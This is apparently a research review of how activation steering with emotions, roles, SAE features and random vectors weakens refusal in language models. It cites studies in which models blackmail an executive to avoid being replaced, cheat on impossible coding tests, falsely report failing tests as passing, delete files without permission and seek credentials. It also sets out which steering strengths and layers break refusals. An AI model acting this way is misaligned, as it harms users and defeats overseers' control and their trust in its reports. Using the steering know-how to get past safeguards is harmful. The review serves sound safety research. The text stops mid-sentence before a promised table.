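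Refusal of a single topic can also be separable. In *REPIT* (2025), Siu, Henry and colleagues weakened refusal on one dangerous topic in five models. The models then complied with roughly 40% to 70% of requests on that topic but only about 10% of other harmful requests. Standard safety tests would mostly miss this change. But the separation wasn't complete. A direction built entirely from other topics also weakened refusal on the target topic, and the researchers conclude that simple subtraction can't remove the overlap.

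### What a finer tool leaves behind

If imprecise interventions cause the side effects, more precise ones should remove them. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*. They used QwQ-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers and sometimes writes that it is probably being tested. They identified 5,000 neurons, individual units in the feed-forward layers, that behaved differently during these remarks, and held each at its average value for the rest of the reasoning. The remarks almost disappeared, but the model also refused less often. The loss of the remarks explained only 4% to 10% of the drop in refusals.

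Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the activation, scaled by how active the neuron is, and many of these vectors had a component along the refusal direction. When the researchers left that component unchanged, they recovered about half of the lost refusals while the remarks stayed rare. Protecting one direction could still be too coarse to recover the rest. It could also be that QwQ-32B refuses partly because it detects that it is being tested, in which case even a perfectly precise intervention on that detection would reduce refusals.

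### Why refusal is an easy case

Refusal probably has a compact mechanism. Whether a model refuses is usually determined at the start of its answer, and refusals use a few stock phrases. In OLMo-3, most of the refusal behavior also appears to be learned during alignment training. Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine similarity of only 0.155 between the refusal direction and its closest counterpart in the base model. By comparison, the directions for moral content, which formed before alignment, kept a similarity of 0.757 with their earlier form.

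Honesty is a different sort of behavior from refusal. A model can mislead in any sentence of an answer, and telling the truth draws on whatever it knows about the subject. Pursuing a goal may take hundreds of steps, with no single point at which the model decides whether to cheat. A compact refusal mechanism is therefore weak evidence about how either behavior works. Orgad and colleagues found direct evidence of such a difference when they studied emergent misalignment. Removing the weights behind harmful answers didn't prevent emergent misalignment, but removing a different small set of weights reduced it.

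## The view that the concepts are linked through the character the model plays

The third explanation depends on what the steered concept means, which matters little in the first two. People who write about desperate characters often have them cut corners, so a model trained on that writing learns to link desperation with behavior that seems unrelated to it, such as cheating at a programming task. If the model uses the same knowledge to work out how its assistant character should behave, strengthening "desperate" should make the assistant cheat more, and strengthening "calm" should make it cheat less. This view therefore predicts the direction of a side effect, while the other two mostly predict only that there will be one.

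### The assistant as a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the fullest version of the argument. To continue a story well, a base model has to keep track of what the people in it want. They gave the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 a scene in which Linda asks her former colleague David for a job reference, unaware that he wants the same job. The model continued with David writing a lukewarm one. Alignment training then uses conversations between a user and a character called the Assistant, and Marks and colleagues hold that it mostly narrows down which character the model is writing. Their reasoning amounts to Bayes' rule:

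P(character | prompt, response) ∝ P(response | prompt, character) · P(character)

On this view, training a model on responses that a malicious person would be more likely to give makes the Assistant more like a malicious person. Proponents explain emergent misalignment the same way.

Developers can't specify what the Assistant should do in every situation, so the model fills the gaps with what it knows about people and fictional characters. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with an unfinished sentence about a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, a stock goal of machines in stories about AI takeover. The model's training is very unlikely to have rewarded that goal.

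They also cite evidence from inside models. When researchers strengthen SAE features that respond to sycophancy or sarcasm in ordinary human writing, the Assistant becomes sycophantic or sarcastic. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence may be lopsided, because representations that a model carries over from human writing may be the easiest for researchers to interpret.

### Building the emotion vectors

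The most detailed test of the idea is the study of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sofroniew and colleagues listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" to "desperate". For each word, they had the model write 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, about 205,000 stories in all. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for an emotion e is

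v_e = average over stories about e − average over all emotions

Because such a vector can also capture things unrelated to emotion, the researchers recorded activations on emotionally neutral transcripts and found the main directions u₁, u₂, … along which these vary, taking enough of them to cover half the variance. They then removed those components:

v_e′ = v_e − Σ (uᵢ·v_e)·uᵢ

The main findings also held without this cleaning.

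The vectors respond to more than emotional words. When a user reported taking Tylenol, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active as the dose went from safe to life-threatening, although only the number in the prompt changed. The vectors reflect whichever emotion matters for the current stretch of text rather than a lasting mood, so they can track a character's emotions while the model writes a story and then the Assistant's again.

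### What the vectors do to preferences

The researchers first tested whether the vectors affect the model's stated preferences. They wrote a list of 64 activities, had the model choose between them in all 4,032 ordered pairs, and converted the choices into Elo scores, a rating system used in chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

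They then steered the model at a strength of 0.5 while it read half of the activities, and did not steer it while it read the other half. Steering with "blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been evenly matched with another would win about 77% of the time after "blissful" steering and 15% after "hostile" steering.

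Across 35 emotion vectors, the effect of steering correlated at r = 0.85 with how closely each vector had tracked preferences in the unsteered model. Someone who had only observed the unsteered model could have predicted most of the differences in steering effects between emotions, and the character view depends on regularities of this kind. But the researchers applied the steering to the words that described the activity. This may have changed how the model interpreted the activity, making fraud seem pleasant, without changing the character who was choosing.

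### Blackmail and cheating

In the first of two safety tests, the model played Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. The company's emails revealed that another AI system was about to replace Alex and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. An early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios, though the released model rarely does. Steering toward "desperate" raised the rate and toward "calm" lowered it. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports a rate of 72% with more "desperate" and less "calm", and 0% with less "desperate" and more "calm".

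Anger had a less regular effect. Sofroniew and colleagues report that a moderate amount increased blackmail, but a large amount made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Revealing the affair isn't blackmail, but it is still unsafe. The result is good evidence for the character view because readers would expect an outburst from a furious character, while a vector that merely damaged the model would be unlikely to turn calculated blackmail into an outburst.

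Weakening "nervous" also increased blackmail, and the researchers suggest this was because the model had lost its hesitation. That is plausible, but a decrease would have been just as easy to explain, since a less frightened character has less need for extreme measures.

The second test used programming tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. In one, the model had to add up a list of numbers in an impossibly short time. It noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property and wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but didn't work in general. The "desperate" signal rose after each failure, spiked when the model considered cheating and fell once the tests passed. Steering with "desperate" increased cheating and steering with "calm" reduced it, which showed that the link was causal.

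When the researchers weakened the "calm" vector, the model produced text in capitals and questions about whether it was supposed to cheat. Strengthening the "desperate" vector increased cheating by the same amount, but the text sometimes seemed composed and methodical. Partly for this reason, the researchers suggest monitoring the vectors as well as the text.

### Repeating the tests on open models

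*Steering Blackmail Through a Model's Emotional State*, a case study on Google's Gemma 3 12B, adds random vectors and a coherence check, two controls that its author says the closest earlier work lacked. The author used 20 pairs of sentences to build one direction from "calm" to "desperate". The unsteered model blackmailed in 67% of runs. Steering toward "calm" reduced this to 13%, with every answer still coherent, and steering toward "desperate" raised it to 80%. With only 15 to 20 runs per condition, the increase amounts to two or three runs, so only the reduction is convincing.

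At double the strength, "calm" eliminated blackmail and left 73% of the answers coherent, while four random vectors of the same size turned every answer into nonsense. The vector's size alone therefore doesn't explain the effect of "calm". But *Steering Blackmail Through a Model's Emotional State* reports no tests of random vectors at the lower strength, where the result was cleanest. It also describes a second direction, which separates runs that end in blackmail from runs that don't. This direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.75 with "calm", yet steering along it barely changed the blackmail rate. Emotion may explain the difference, or the author may have steered the second direction at the wrong layer or strength.

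Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, ran a better-controlled test of cheating. Their main benchmark uses coding tasks with contradictory tests, so the model can pass only by cheating, for example by editing the tests against instructions. They suspected that the important factor is a general sense that a task is going badly, so they built a "task badness" direction from stories about everyday jobs, such as tuning a piano, that go badly or well. The stories contained no cheating, and the instructions for writing them ruled out emotional words. The table shows how often Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B cheated on one task when they subtracted different directions at a strength of 0.25.

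| Direction subtracted | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Random vector | about 97% |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Task is impossible | 80% |
| Task is hard but progressing | 77% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task badness | 39% |

The order is roughly what the character view predicts, and the result with the random vector shows that steering strength alone doesn't explain it. On a second task, the unsteered model cheated in 41% of runs. Adding the task badness vector raised the rate to 87%, and adding the desperation vector raised it to 83%. At these strengths, the model always recognized that it couldn't satisfy the tests. Steering mainly changed how long it kept submitting honest fixes before cheating, which looks more like a change in temperament than in understanding.

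It is harder to explain why subtracting the nostalgia vector reduced cheating by 14 points, almost half as much as subtracting the desperation vector did. Sofroniew and colleagues found that nostalgia belongs with the quiet, low-intensity emotions, so subtracting it should, if anything, make a character more agitated. Many emotion vectors may therefore have some effects in common that don't depend on the particular emotion.

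When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues steered more strongly, subtracting task badness at a strength of 0.5, Qwen never cheated, but in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that a failing test had passed. It no longer registered its failures, so it had no reason to cheat. The researchers also note that in unsteered runs, the task-badness signal rises before cheating by only about a tenth of the amount of steering needed to change behavior. A sense of failure therefore probably accounts for only part of the cheating that happens without steering.

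Results from two other models gave partial support. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, subtracting task badness lowered cheating from 18.7% to 4.0% on programming problems where a forbidden function could supply the answer, but adding it didn't increase cheating. In Gemma-4-31B, steering could raise cheating from 42% to 56% or lower it to 20% on a task with contradictory tests. It had no effect on a business task where the cheat was to open a competitor's file and the instructions left it unclear whether that was allowed. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that the direction affects only cheating that the model recognizes as cheating. This would fit a character under pressure, who has to overcome scruples only when there is a rule to break.

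### When calm makes things worse

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model than Sonnet 4.5, describes an experiment in which steering the model toward pleasant emotions made it less safe. Researchers collected records of coding sessions in which Claude had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. They cut each record off just before the destructive step and had an early version of Mythos Preview continue from there while they steered it with vectors for emotions and personality traits. The "peaceful" and "relaxed" vectors increased destructive actions. The "frustration" and "paranoia" vectors reduced them, as did vectors for careful personalities, such as "perfectionist" and "cautious".

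These vectors seem to work by changing how often the model stops to think before acting. Anthropic calls the effect of the emotions "somewhat unexpected" and compares it with the way bad moods make people ruminate and hesitate. Relaxed people can be careless, so the result is compatible with the character view. But "calm" had reduced blackmail and cheating, and human writing includes both people who cheat out of desperation and people who make careless mistakes when relaxed. To predict an emotion's effect, one would first have to know which of these patterns a situation brings out.

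The effects of other concepts are also hard to predict from their labels. In one session, the model was searching for login credentials it had no access to. Strengthening an SAE feature for "unsafe and risky code" made it stop and refuse, and weakening the feature made it pursue the task by ordinary means. Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky act and disapproval of it, and that the disapproval dominates at high strength. In some other settings, moderate strengthening made misbehavior more common, but further strengthening suppressed it.

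### Emotions or situations

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that emotions may be the wrong way to describe these vectors. People in certain situations tend to feel certain emotions, so a vector built from stories about desperate people will also capture being trapped with few options. The model might be responding to the situation, which the emotion only roughly describes. Peiris points out that "paranoia" is an emotional state and "perfectionist" is a personality trait, yet both made Mythos Preview more careful, which would make sense if both suggest a situation that calls for caution. The model also sometimes wrote composed text while "desperate" was making it cheat, which is further evidence for this view.

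The second point is weak, since desperate people can keep their composure. Peiris also finds it odd that "satisfied" rose in Mythos Preview as it presented an incorrect proof, but a person who wrongly believes a job is finished may be satisfied too.

*Breaking Bad* tests this more directly. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues split the task badness direction into a mood part, which lies within the space spanned by 53 emotion vectors, and a task part, which is at right angles to all of them. They scaled the two parts to the same length and subtracted each separately. Subtracting the mood part reduced Qwen's cheating from 97% to 33%, while subtracting the task part reduced it only to 70%. This favors an explanation based on emotions, but it isn't conclusive, because the emotion vectors also come from stories and may represent the situations in those stories as well as the emotions.

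Whether the model responds to desperation or to being trapped matters less for entanglement than it seems, because either concept affects cheating through its meaning, based on how people in stories behave. The character view also does not require the model to be desperate, only to represent how desperate people act and write accordingly. It is therefore compatible with the objection of two psychologists, Goldenberg and Gross, who argue that real emotions narrow attention, speed up decisions and persist for a while, whereas the vectors in Claude do none of this and merely represent emotion concepts.

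### Roles and sycophancy

If the concepts are linked through the character the model plays, changing the whole role should work as well as changing one emotion. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) tested this on sycophancy, using ready-made vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge. Each vector is the difference between a model's activations when it plays the role and when it acts as its usual assistant, and none was designed with sycophancy in mind. For comparison, the researchers built a targeted vector from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers.

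They then gave two models philosophical questions in which the user states an opinion and the model picks one of two answers, and measured

s = log p(answer that agrees with the user) − log p(other answer)

On average, the role vectors for Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge lowered s 68% as much as the targeted vector did in Gemma 2 27B, and 98% as much in Qwen 3 32B. The comparison is different for the answers the models preferred. In Gemma, the role vectors reduced sycophantic answers by about 9 percentage points from a baseline of 60%, matching the targeted vector. In Qwen, they reduced them by an average of 13 points from a baseline of 84%, compared with 21 for the targeted vector. The Judge vector reduced them by only 4 points.

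Random vectors had little effect on s in Gemma, so the roles' effect there is probably real. In Qwen, random vectors lowered s by 0.76 on average, compared with 1.93 for the three roles, and their effects varied widely. Part of the roles' effect in Qwen may therefore come from adding any vector of that size, and the same applies to the targeted vector's effect.

The role vectors had cosine similarities below 0.17 with the targeted sycophancy vector, so they are unlikely to represent the same direction. When steered toward Skeptic or Judge, Qwen still gave the right answer on all 16 factual claims, so it hadn't simply started to contradict everything.

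The names of other roles predicted their effects poorly. Peacekeeper, Pacifist and Collaborator should have made the models more agreeable, but they had no reliable effect in Gemma, and Qwen was already so sycophantic that it had little room to change. Kelkar and colleagues reduced sycophancy in Gemma by steering toward two further roles, Scientist and Contrarian, but in Qwen by steering away from them. The Contrarian result in Qwen is hard to explain through character, because becoming less contrarian would not normally make a person flatter others less. Qwen's sensitivity to random vectors may explain some of this, but it may also explain some of the successes.

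### A concept with no obvious character

The character view should work best for emotions and roles, because they are about how people behave. It is harder to apply to a concept like "brand identity". Suppose strengthening that concept made a model carry out harmful requests. One could say that the concept turns the Assistant into a marketing copywriter who writes whatever the client wants. But if the model refused more often instead, the view could explain that too, because companies guard their reputations and a brand-conscious assistant might do the same.

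Marks and colleagues suggest a different kind of answer for the optimized, near-gibberish strings that attackers add to harmful requests. They doubt that the model sees the Assistant as someone who would obey a user for typing such a string. They guess that the string exploits a bug, so that the model still plays the Assistant but plays it badly, as a drunk author might write a character badly.

A large "brand identity" vector could work in the same way. This answer is reasonable, but it no longer explains the effect by the concept's meaning, so it amounts to the second view. It also makes the character view impossible to disprove if people call every unexpected effect a bug.

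Experiments could distinguish the two answers. If steering toward "brand identity" turns the Assistant into a copywriter, the steered model's answers to harmless questions should read like marketing, and asking the unsteered model to play a copywriter should also weaken its refusals. If playing the role doesn't weaken refusals but steering with a random vector of the same size does, the character explains little of the effect.

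## Whether an unrelated concept does more than random noise

If a random vector of the same size weakens refusal as much as the "brand identity" vector does, steering with the concept has shown only that refusal is fragile. The effect may not depend on the concept's meaning, so there may be no link between brand identity and refusal to explain.

### A thousand vectors of each kind

Korznikov and colleagues made this comparison on the 100 harmful prompts in JailbreakBench, which cover ten categories, including fraud, malware and physical harm. They drew 1,000 random vectors for each of three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B. For Llama, they also took 1,000 features from Goodfire's SAE. They tried every vector on every prompt, which gave 100,000 answers for each kind of vector in each model. Without steering, the models complied with none of the prompts.

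Another model, Qwen3-8B, judged the answers. When the researchers checked 100 answers it had marked harmful, they disagreed with its verdict on six. The check couldn't reveal harmful answers the judge had missed. It also covered only Llama under random steering, so the judge may be more or less reliable on text steered with SAE features.

Before the main test, the researchers tried steering strengths from 0.25 to 2 on a single prompt, a request for a bomb-making tutorial. In Llama, random vectors worked most often at a strength of 2, where 18% of them produced a harmful answer. In Falcon, the rate peaked at 3% at a strength of 0.75, because stronger steering made the answers incoherent and the judge counted those as safe. Random vectors worked most often in Llama when applied at layer 16, halfway through the model, and far less often in the late layers.

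### How the results changed between versions

In the first version of their paper, a September 2025 preprint, Korznikov and colleagues reported that benign features were more dangerous than noise. In the abstract they published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they call the two "comparable". A February 2026 revision gives the details.

| | Preprint | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance with random vectors, across models | 2–27% | 1–13% |
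| Benign features compared with random vectors | 2–4 points higher | "comparable" |
| Features that broke at least five prompts | 668 of 1,000 | 353 of 1,000 |
| Steering strength in Llama's main test | 2 | 0.75 |

The last row probably explains most of the others. The researchers reran the main test at a strength that costs Llama less than 1% of its accuracy on MMLU, and weaker steering broke fewer refusals. (One caption in the revision still gives the old count of 668.)

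At this strength, steering Llama with SAE features produced the same average harmful compliance rate as steering it with random vectors, 4.6%. Of the 1,000 random vectors, 387 made the model comply with at least five harmful prompts, compared with 353 of the 1,000 features, a difference that could easily be chance.

The paper's practical warning still holds after the revision, because someone who steers Llama with an ordinary feature has roughly a one in twenty chance of breaking its refusal of a given harmful prompt, whether or not the feature's meaning is the cause. The revised paper has too little evidence to show that meaningful directions are generally more dangerous than random ones. Korznikov and colleagues still report that features raise harmful compliance by 1 to 4 points more than random vectors do, but this figure comes from a single prompt, the bomb prompt.

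The pattern of failures also looks more like noise than like a link between concepts. If "brand identity" weakened refusal through its meaning, it should work best on related requests, such as writing fake customer reviews, and features with other meanings should work best on other kinds of requests. Instead, random vectors and features both broke refusals most often in the same categories, so the outcome seems to have depended more on the request than on the concept. In Llama, refusals broke about 13% of the time on fraud and deception prompts, but only about 0.1% of the time on prompts about sexual content and economic harm. A feature's success in one category hardly predicted its success in another, and the same was true of random vectors.

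The "brand identity" example also has a selection problem, because the researchers chose it for a closer look as one of the most effective of the 1,000 features. The most effective of 1,000 random vectors would look impressive too, but it would have no label for people to try to explain.

### Why the tie is not conclusive

The main test added the two kinds of vector at different layers. Korznikov and colleagues added the features at layer 19, because Goodfire trained its SAE there, but added the random vectors at layer 16, where Llama is most vulnerable to them. At layer 19, random vectors would probably have scored below 4.6%, and the features would then have scored higher. The bomb-prompt comparison used the same layer and strength for both, and the features scored higher. Features may therefore still have a small average advantage.

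A few features were far more effective than the average. If every vector had the same chance of breaking each prompt, the number of broken prompts per vector would cluster around 4.6, and only about one vector in 1,000 would break more than 12. The seven most effective features broke between 25 and 35 each. Chance alone can't explain that, so some directions are more dangerous than others. The feature that broke 35 prompts responds to modal verbs such as "can" and "should". It may be more relevant to safety than it sounds, because models often begin a refusal with "I can't".

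However, a direction may be dangerous for reasons unrelated to its meaning. If all random vectors were equally dangerous, the average number of prompts they broke implies that about 490 of them should have broken at least five. Only 387 did, so a minority of random vectors must have broken a disproportionate number of prompts. The most dangerous features would have to break more prompts than the most dangerous random vectors at the same layer before anyone could attribute their effect to their meaning.

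It is also unclear how well SAE features represent concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs while keeping some parts at or near their random starting values. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting vector. These restricted SAEs did almost as well as normal ones on standard tests. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for how well people or models can interpret the features, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted edits to a model.

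They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features to check which ones the SAEs recovered. In the more realistic of two settings, three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, even though they accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations. The recovered features were mostly the ones that occurred most often.

If many SAE features are partly arbitrary directions with plausible labels, then comparing 1,000 features with 1,000 random vectors is a poor test of whether concepts matter, because the two groups would tie even if real concepts were closely linked to refusal. Not all features are arbitrary, since the "Portugal" feature does make Llama write in Portuguese, and *Sanity Checks* examined SAEs other than Goodfire's. Still, its findings make the tie weaker evidence against a link between unrelated concepts and refusal.

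### Russian and Arabic

Directions built by subtracting averages avoid the problems of SAEs but have problems of their own. *The Rogue Scalpel* built such directions for several languages and steered Llama-3.1-8B with them. The harmful compliance rate was 12.4% for Russian, 9.9% for Turkish, 2.4% for French and 0.9% for Arabic.

This spread is good evidence that the vector's direction matters. If only its size mattered, all four languages should have had about the same effect. Shrinking every other signal therefore can't fully explain how a large vector weakens refusal. At a strength of 0.75, any vector at right angles to the activation leaves 80% of the existing refusal signal after rescaling, whichever language it represents.

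It is less clear whether a vector's meaning matters. Steering toward another language takes the model out of English, where its refusals are most reliable, and this was one possible explanation of the Portugal case. It fits the results for Russian and Turkish, but Arabic should then have weakened refusal too, and its rate of unsafe answers is well below the average for random vectors. The Arabic vector may have made more answers incoherent, which the judge would have marked as safe. Or the four vectors may differ for the same reason that random vectors differ from each other. One of the researchers suspects that the ranking of the languages is specific to this model, which would also count against an explanation based on what the languages have in common.

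### What a fair control looks like

Steering with a concept can clearly have more effect than random noise when researchers measure the effect they intended. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), a vector for explaining by analogy raised Gemma-2-9B-IT's overall score from about 3.22 to 3.94, while random vectors of the same size left it unchanged even at double the strength. Noise is very unlikely to produce a good analogy, but it can break a refusal much more easily, because the model can already answer most harmful requests and the noise only has to disrupt the refusal. Random noise therefore sets a higher baseline for side effects on refusal than for most effects of steering.

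The random baseline also depends on the strength at which researchers make the comparison. *Genesis Steering* (2026) tested vectors at every whole-number strength and counted a harmful prompt as flipped if the model gave a coherent answer at any of them. By this generous measure, a random direction flipped 11.7% of harmful prompts in Tülu-3-8B, an open model, while vectors built from examples of refusal and compliance flipped more than 90%. A concept with a flip rate between these two figures would be hard to interpret without knowing how much the rate varies among random directions.

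A single random vector doesn't show that variation, as an experiment on Qwen3.6-27B illustrates. The research update *steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* subtracted activations for prompts that promised a human grader from activations for prompts that promised a grading script. It found that steering toward the script made the model more willing to take violent actions in test scenarios. A reader reran part of the study and included a random vector of the same size. The table gives the results of subtracting and then adding each vector at a strength of 0.3.

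| Test | Grader vector (−0.3 / +0.3) | Random vector (−0.3 / +0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Killing someone | 14% / 84% | 54% / 36% |
| Leaking information | 34% / 92% | 94% / 48% |
| Reward hacking (score) | 5 / 32 | 17 / 14 |

The grader vector affects killing and reward hacking (gaming how a task is scored) much more than noise does. For leaking, the random vector made a difference of 46 points, nearly as much as the grader vector's 58. A random vector's opposite is just as random, so two random vectors of the same size can differ by that much. At a strength of 0.1, both vectors made a difference of 16 points on leaking, but in opposite directions. In *Breaking Bad*, emotion vectors reduced cheating while a random vector left it unchanged. Given this variation, that random vector may have had no effect only by chance, but the emotion effects are large enough that this is unlikely to matter.

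Random noise may also be too easy a control. Activations vary far more along some directions than others, so, unlike a vector built from real text, a vector drawn evenly from all 4,096 dimensions lies mostly along directions the model seldom uses. To find out whether a particular concept matters, researchers should compare it with other concepts equally unrelated to the behavior.

Some evidence suggests that a concept would rarely show a larger effect than this stricter control. Researchers at UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, tried to suppress the open-weight model GLM-5's awareness of being tested, then put it through a blackmail scenario. A report on gentic.news suggests that a vector about where things sit on a shelf changed the blackmail rate as much as a vector about evaluations did. If so, steering with almost any concept may change safety behavior. That would support entanglement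 in a broad sense but undermine most explanations of why one particular concept has its effect.

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used a control of this kind for refusal. Steering two models with a randomly chosen SAE feature brought their refusals close to zero on both safe and unsafe prompts. The paper plausibly attributes this to indiscriminate disruption. But a randomly chosen feature may represent a real concept rather than noise, so the test would also need a random vector to show whether any large change to the activations has the same effect. A refusal rate near zero also doesn't mean that the models gave harmful answers, because incoherent text doesn't count as a refusal.

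### Whether strong steering resembles normal use

Nobody adds vectors to a model's activations in an ordinary conversation, and even a strength of 0.75 turns an activation by about 37 degrees. Smaller random vectors seem to have little effect. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), an early paper on steering, tested a random vector on GPT-2-XL, an older and much smaller model. The vector was the same size as one from "calm" to "anger", and it made no visible difference to the kind of text the model wrote until it was ten times as large.

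Steering can damage refusal without ruining the model, though. Llama's MMLU score barely changed at a strength of 0.75, so a developer who checked only general ability would conclude that this strength was fine. In a 2024 study of feature steering, Anthropic used such a check to define a "sweet spot", a range of strengths that change a model's output without reducing its abilities. The same range worked for every feature tested. *The Rogue Scalpel* gives a reason not to treat such a range as safe, since refusals can fail inside it.

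This matters to people who use commercial steering tools. Korznikov and colleagues strengthened a "brand identity" feature through Goodfire's public interface at its default settings, and Llama complied with several harmful requests. They gave only a handful of examples, for a feature chosen for its effectiveness, so the results show that the failure can happen at commercial settings but not how often.

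Changing what a model reads would give better evidence than changing its activations, because the effect couldn't then be an artifact of oversized vectors. *Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?*, an ICML 2026 workshop study, added neutral instructions to harmful requests and found that models of different types and sizes refused less often. Text unrelated to harm can therefore weaken refusal without steering.

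The researchers then looked inside one small model, Qwen3-1.7B. They built directions for refusal, harm and instructions by subtracting averages. These directions carried partly shared and partly separate information about harm and instructions. The neutral instructions also appeared to shift the geometry of refusal. When they were present, a steering vector built from prompts without instructions was not enough to restore refusals, but vectors related to instructions and not to refusal did restore them.

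This looks more like a link than noise. If the instructions had only added noise to the model's activations, pushing them along the original direction should have restored much of the lost refusal behavior, and it is hard to see why instruction vectors would do better. Random vectors of the same size are still needed as a control here too, although noise usually breaks refusals and would have to restore them in this experiment.

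Instructions, however, are more closely related to safety behavior than brand identity is. Developers train models both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and these aims conflict when a request is harmful. An extra instruction, even a neutral one, may make compliance more likely by giving the model one more thing to follow.

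## Whether overlap with the refusal direction explains the effect

A vector unrelated to harm could still weaken refusal if it points partly away from the refusal direction, because adding it would lower the refusal signal. This would explain why labels predict side effects so poorly and why random vectors have side effects at all. Researchers have tested two predictions of this explanation: vectors that point further away from the refusal direction should do more damage, and removing the part of a vector that overlaps with the refusal direction should stop the damage.

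### An invented example

Suppose a model's activations have a length of 100, and the model refuses whenever an activation extends more than 8 units along the refusal direction. A harmful request produces an activation at 12, so the model refuses it with a margin of 4. (All these numbers are invented.) Adding a vector with steering strength s, whose cosine similarity with the refusal direction is c, moves the request to

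12 + 100·s·c

A concept with c = −0.1 at a strength of 0.5 moves it to 7, and the model complies. A cosine of −0.1 puts the two directions about 96 degrees apart, nearly a right angle, so a small overlap is enough to break the refusal.

Random vectors usually overlap even less. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and the refusal direction averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. The table shows how often a random vector would break this refusal.

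| Steering strength | Cosine needed | Distance from average | Random vectors that break the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.080 | 5.1 standard deviations | fewer than 1 in a million |
| 0.75 | −0.053 | 3.4 | about 1 in 3,000 |
| 1 | −0.040 | 2.6 | 0.5% |
| 2 | −0.020 | 1.3 | 10% |

### Nine traits in six models

Li and colleagues tested the first prediction on Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and four Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They built vectors for nine traits, such as sycophancy, openness and survival instinct, none directly about refusal. They multiplied each vector by factors from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured the harmful compliance rate on JailbreakBench, using both the plain requests and two simple kinds of adversarial wording.

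Steering mostly changed the rate by less than 15 points on plain requests. With adversarial wording, some traits raised it by up to 57 points and others lowered it by up to 50. Reversing a vector roughly reversed its effect, as expected if steering moves the refusal signal up or down.

For each trait, Li and colleagues calculated how fast harmful compliance rose as they increased the multiplier m, and fitted a straight line that predicts this from the vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction r:

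slope = [rate(m = 1.5) − rate(m = −1.5)] / 3

slope ≈ a + b·cos(v, r)

With the adversarial wording that gave the clearest effects, the line accounted for at least 85% of the variation between traits (R² ≥ 0.85) in five of the models. In the smallest, Qwen 3B, it accounted for only 2%. But steering changed that model's harmful compliance by an average of 1.4 points with this wording, compared with 20.6 points in Qwen 14B, so there was almost no effect to predict. R² for Qwen 3B was 0.66 on plain requests and 0.88 with the other wording.

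The line was also steeper in larger Qwen models. When the cosine was 0.1 lower, each unit of the multiplier added about 19 more points in the 32B model and about 13 more in the 7B model. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to overlap with the refusal direction. But vector length may explain part of the trend, because the multiplier scales each vector's own length and the cosine does not depend on length.

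The high R² values rest on only nine traits per model. The trait directions also fall into two groups, one pointing toward refusal and one pointing away from it. A line can fit two separate groups well even if the exact amount of overlap matters little within each group.

The models' responses to harmless requests provide further support. A vector for self-awareness, which points away from refusal, made the Qwen models refuse fewer of these requests, while a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights, which points toward refusal, made them refuse many more. General damage to the models would not easily produce these opposite effects.

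Li and colleagues conclude that a vector's effect on safety depends on geometry, not meaning. However, the overlap may come from meaning. The refusal direction is the difference between harmful and harmless requests, and hostility toward LGBTQ people resembles the content of some harmful requests, so a vector for that hostility could overlap with the refusal direction. Similarly, sycophancy is a tendency to go along with the user, so its vector would naturally point away from refusal.

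### Removing the overlap

To test the second prediction, Li and colleagues removed the part of each trait vector that lies along the refusal direction. This reduced the average change in harmful compliance by only 11% in Qwen 3B and by 15% to 25% in the other models. In Qwen 14B, with the wording used for the main regression, the average change fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points. Overlap with the refusal direction therefore explains only a small part of the change, though it is much better at predicting which traits are dangerous.

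These results are compatible because a high R² doesn't require the overlap to be the main cause. If vectors pointing away from the refusal direction also tend to disturb other things that control refusal, the cosine would predict the total damage, but removing the overlap would prevent only part of it. Li and colleagues suggest that the remaining damage comes from other refusal directions or from later layers that recreate the overlap. Both explanations fit the findings of Wollschläger and colleagues.

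*Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) uses optimization to find the direction to remove. The search starts with a random direction and adjusts it until the steered model, with that direction removed from the trait vector, is at least as likely as the unsteered one to begin its answers to harmful requests with typical refusal words. Two constraints keep the trait's effect close to the original and prevent extra refusals of harmless requests. The table shows harmful compliance rates averaged over three traits, with plain requests and six kinds of attack.

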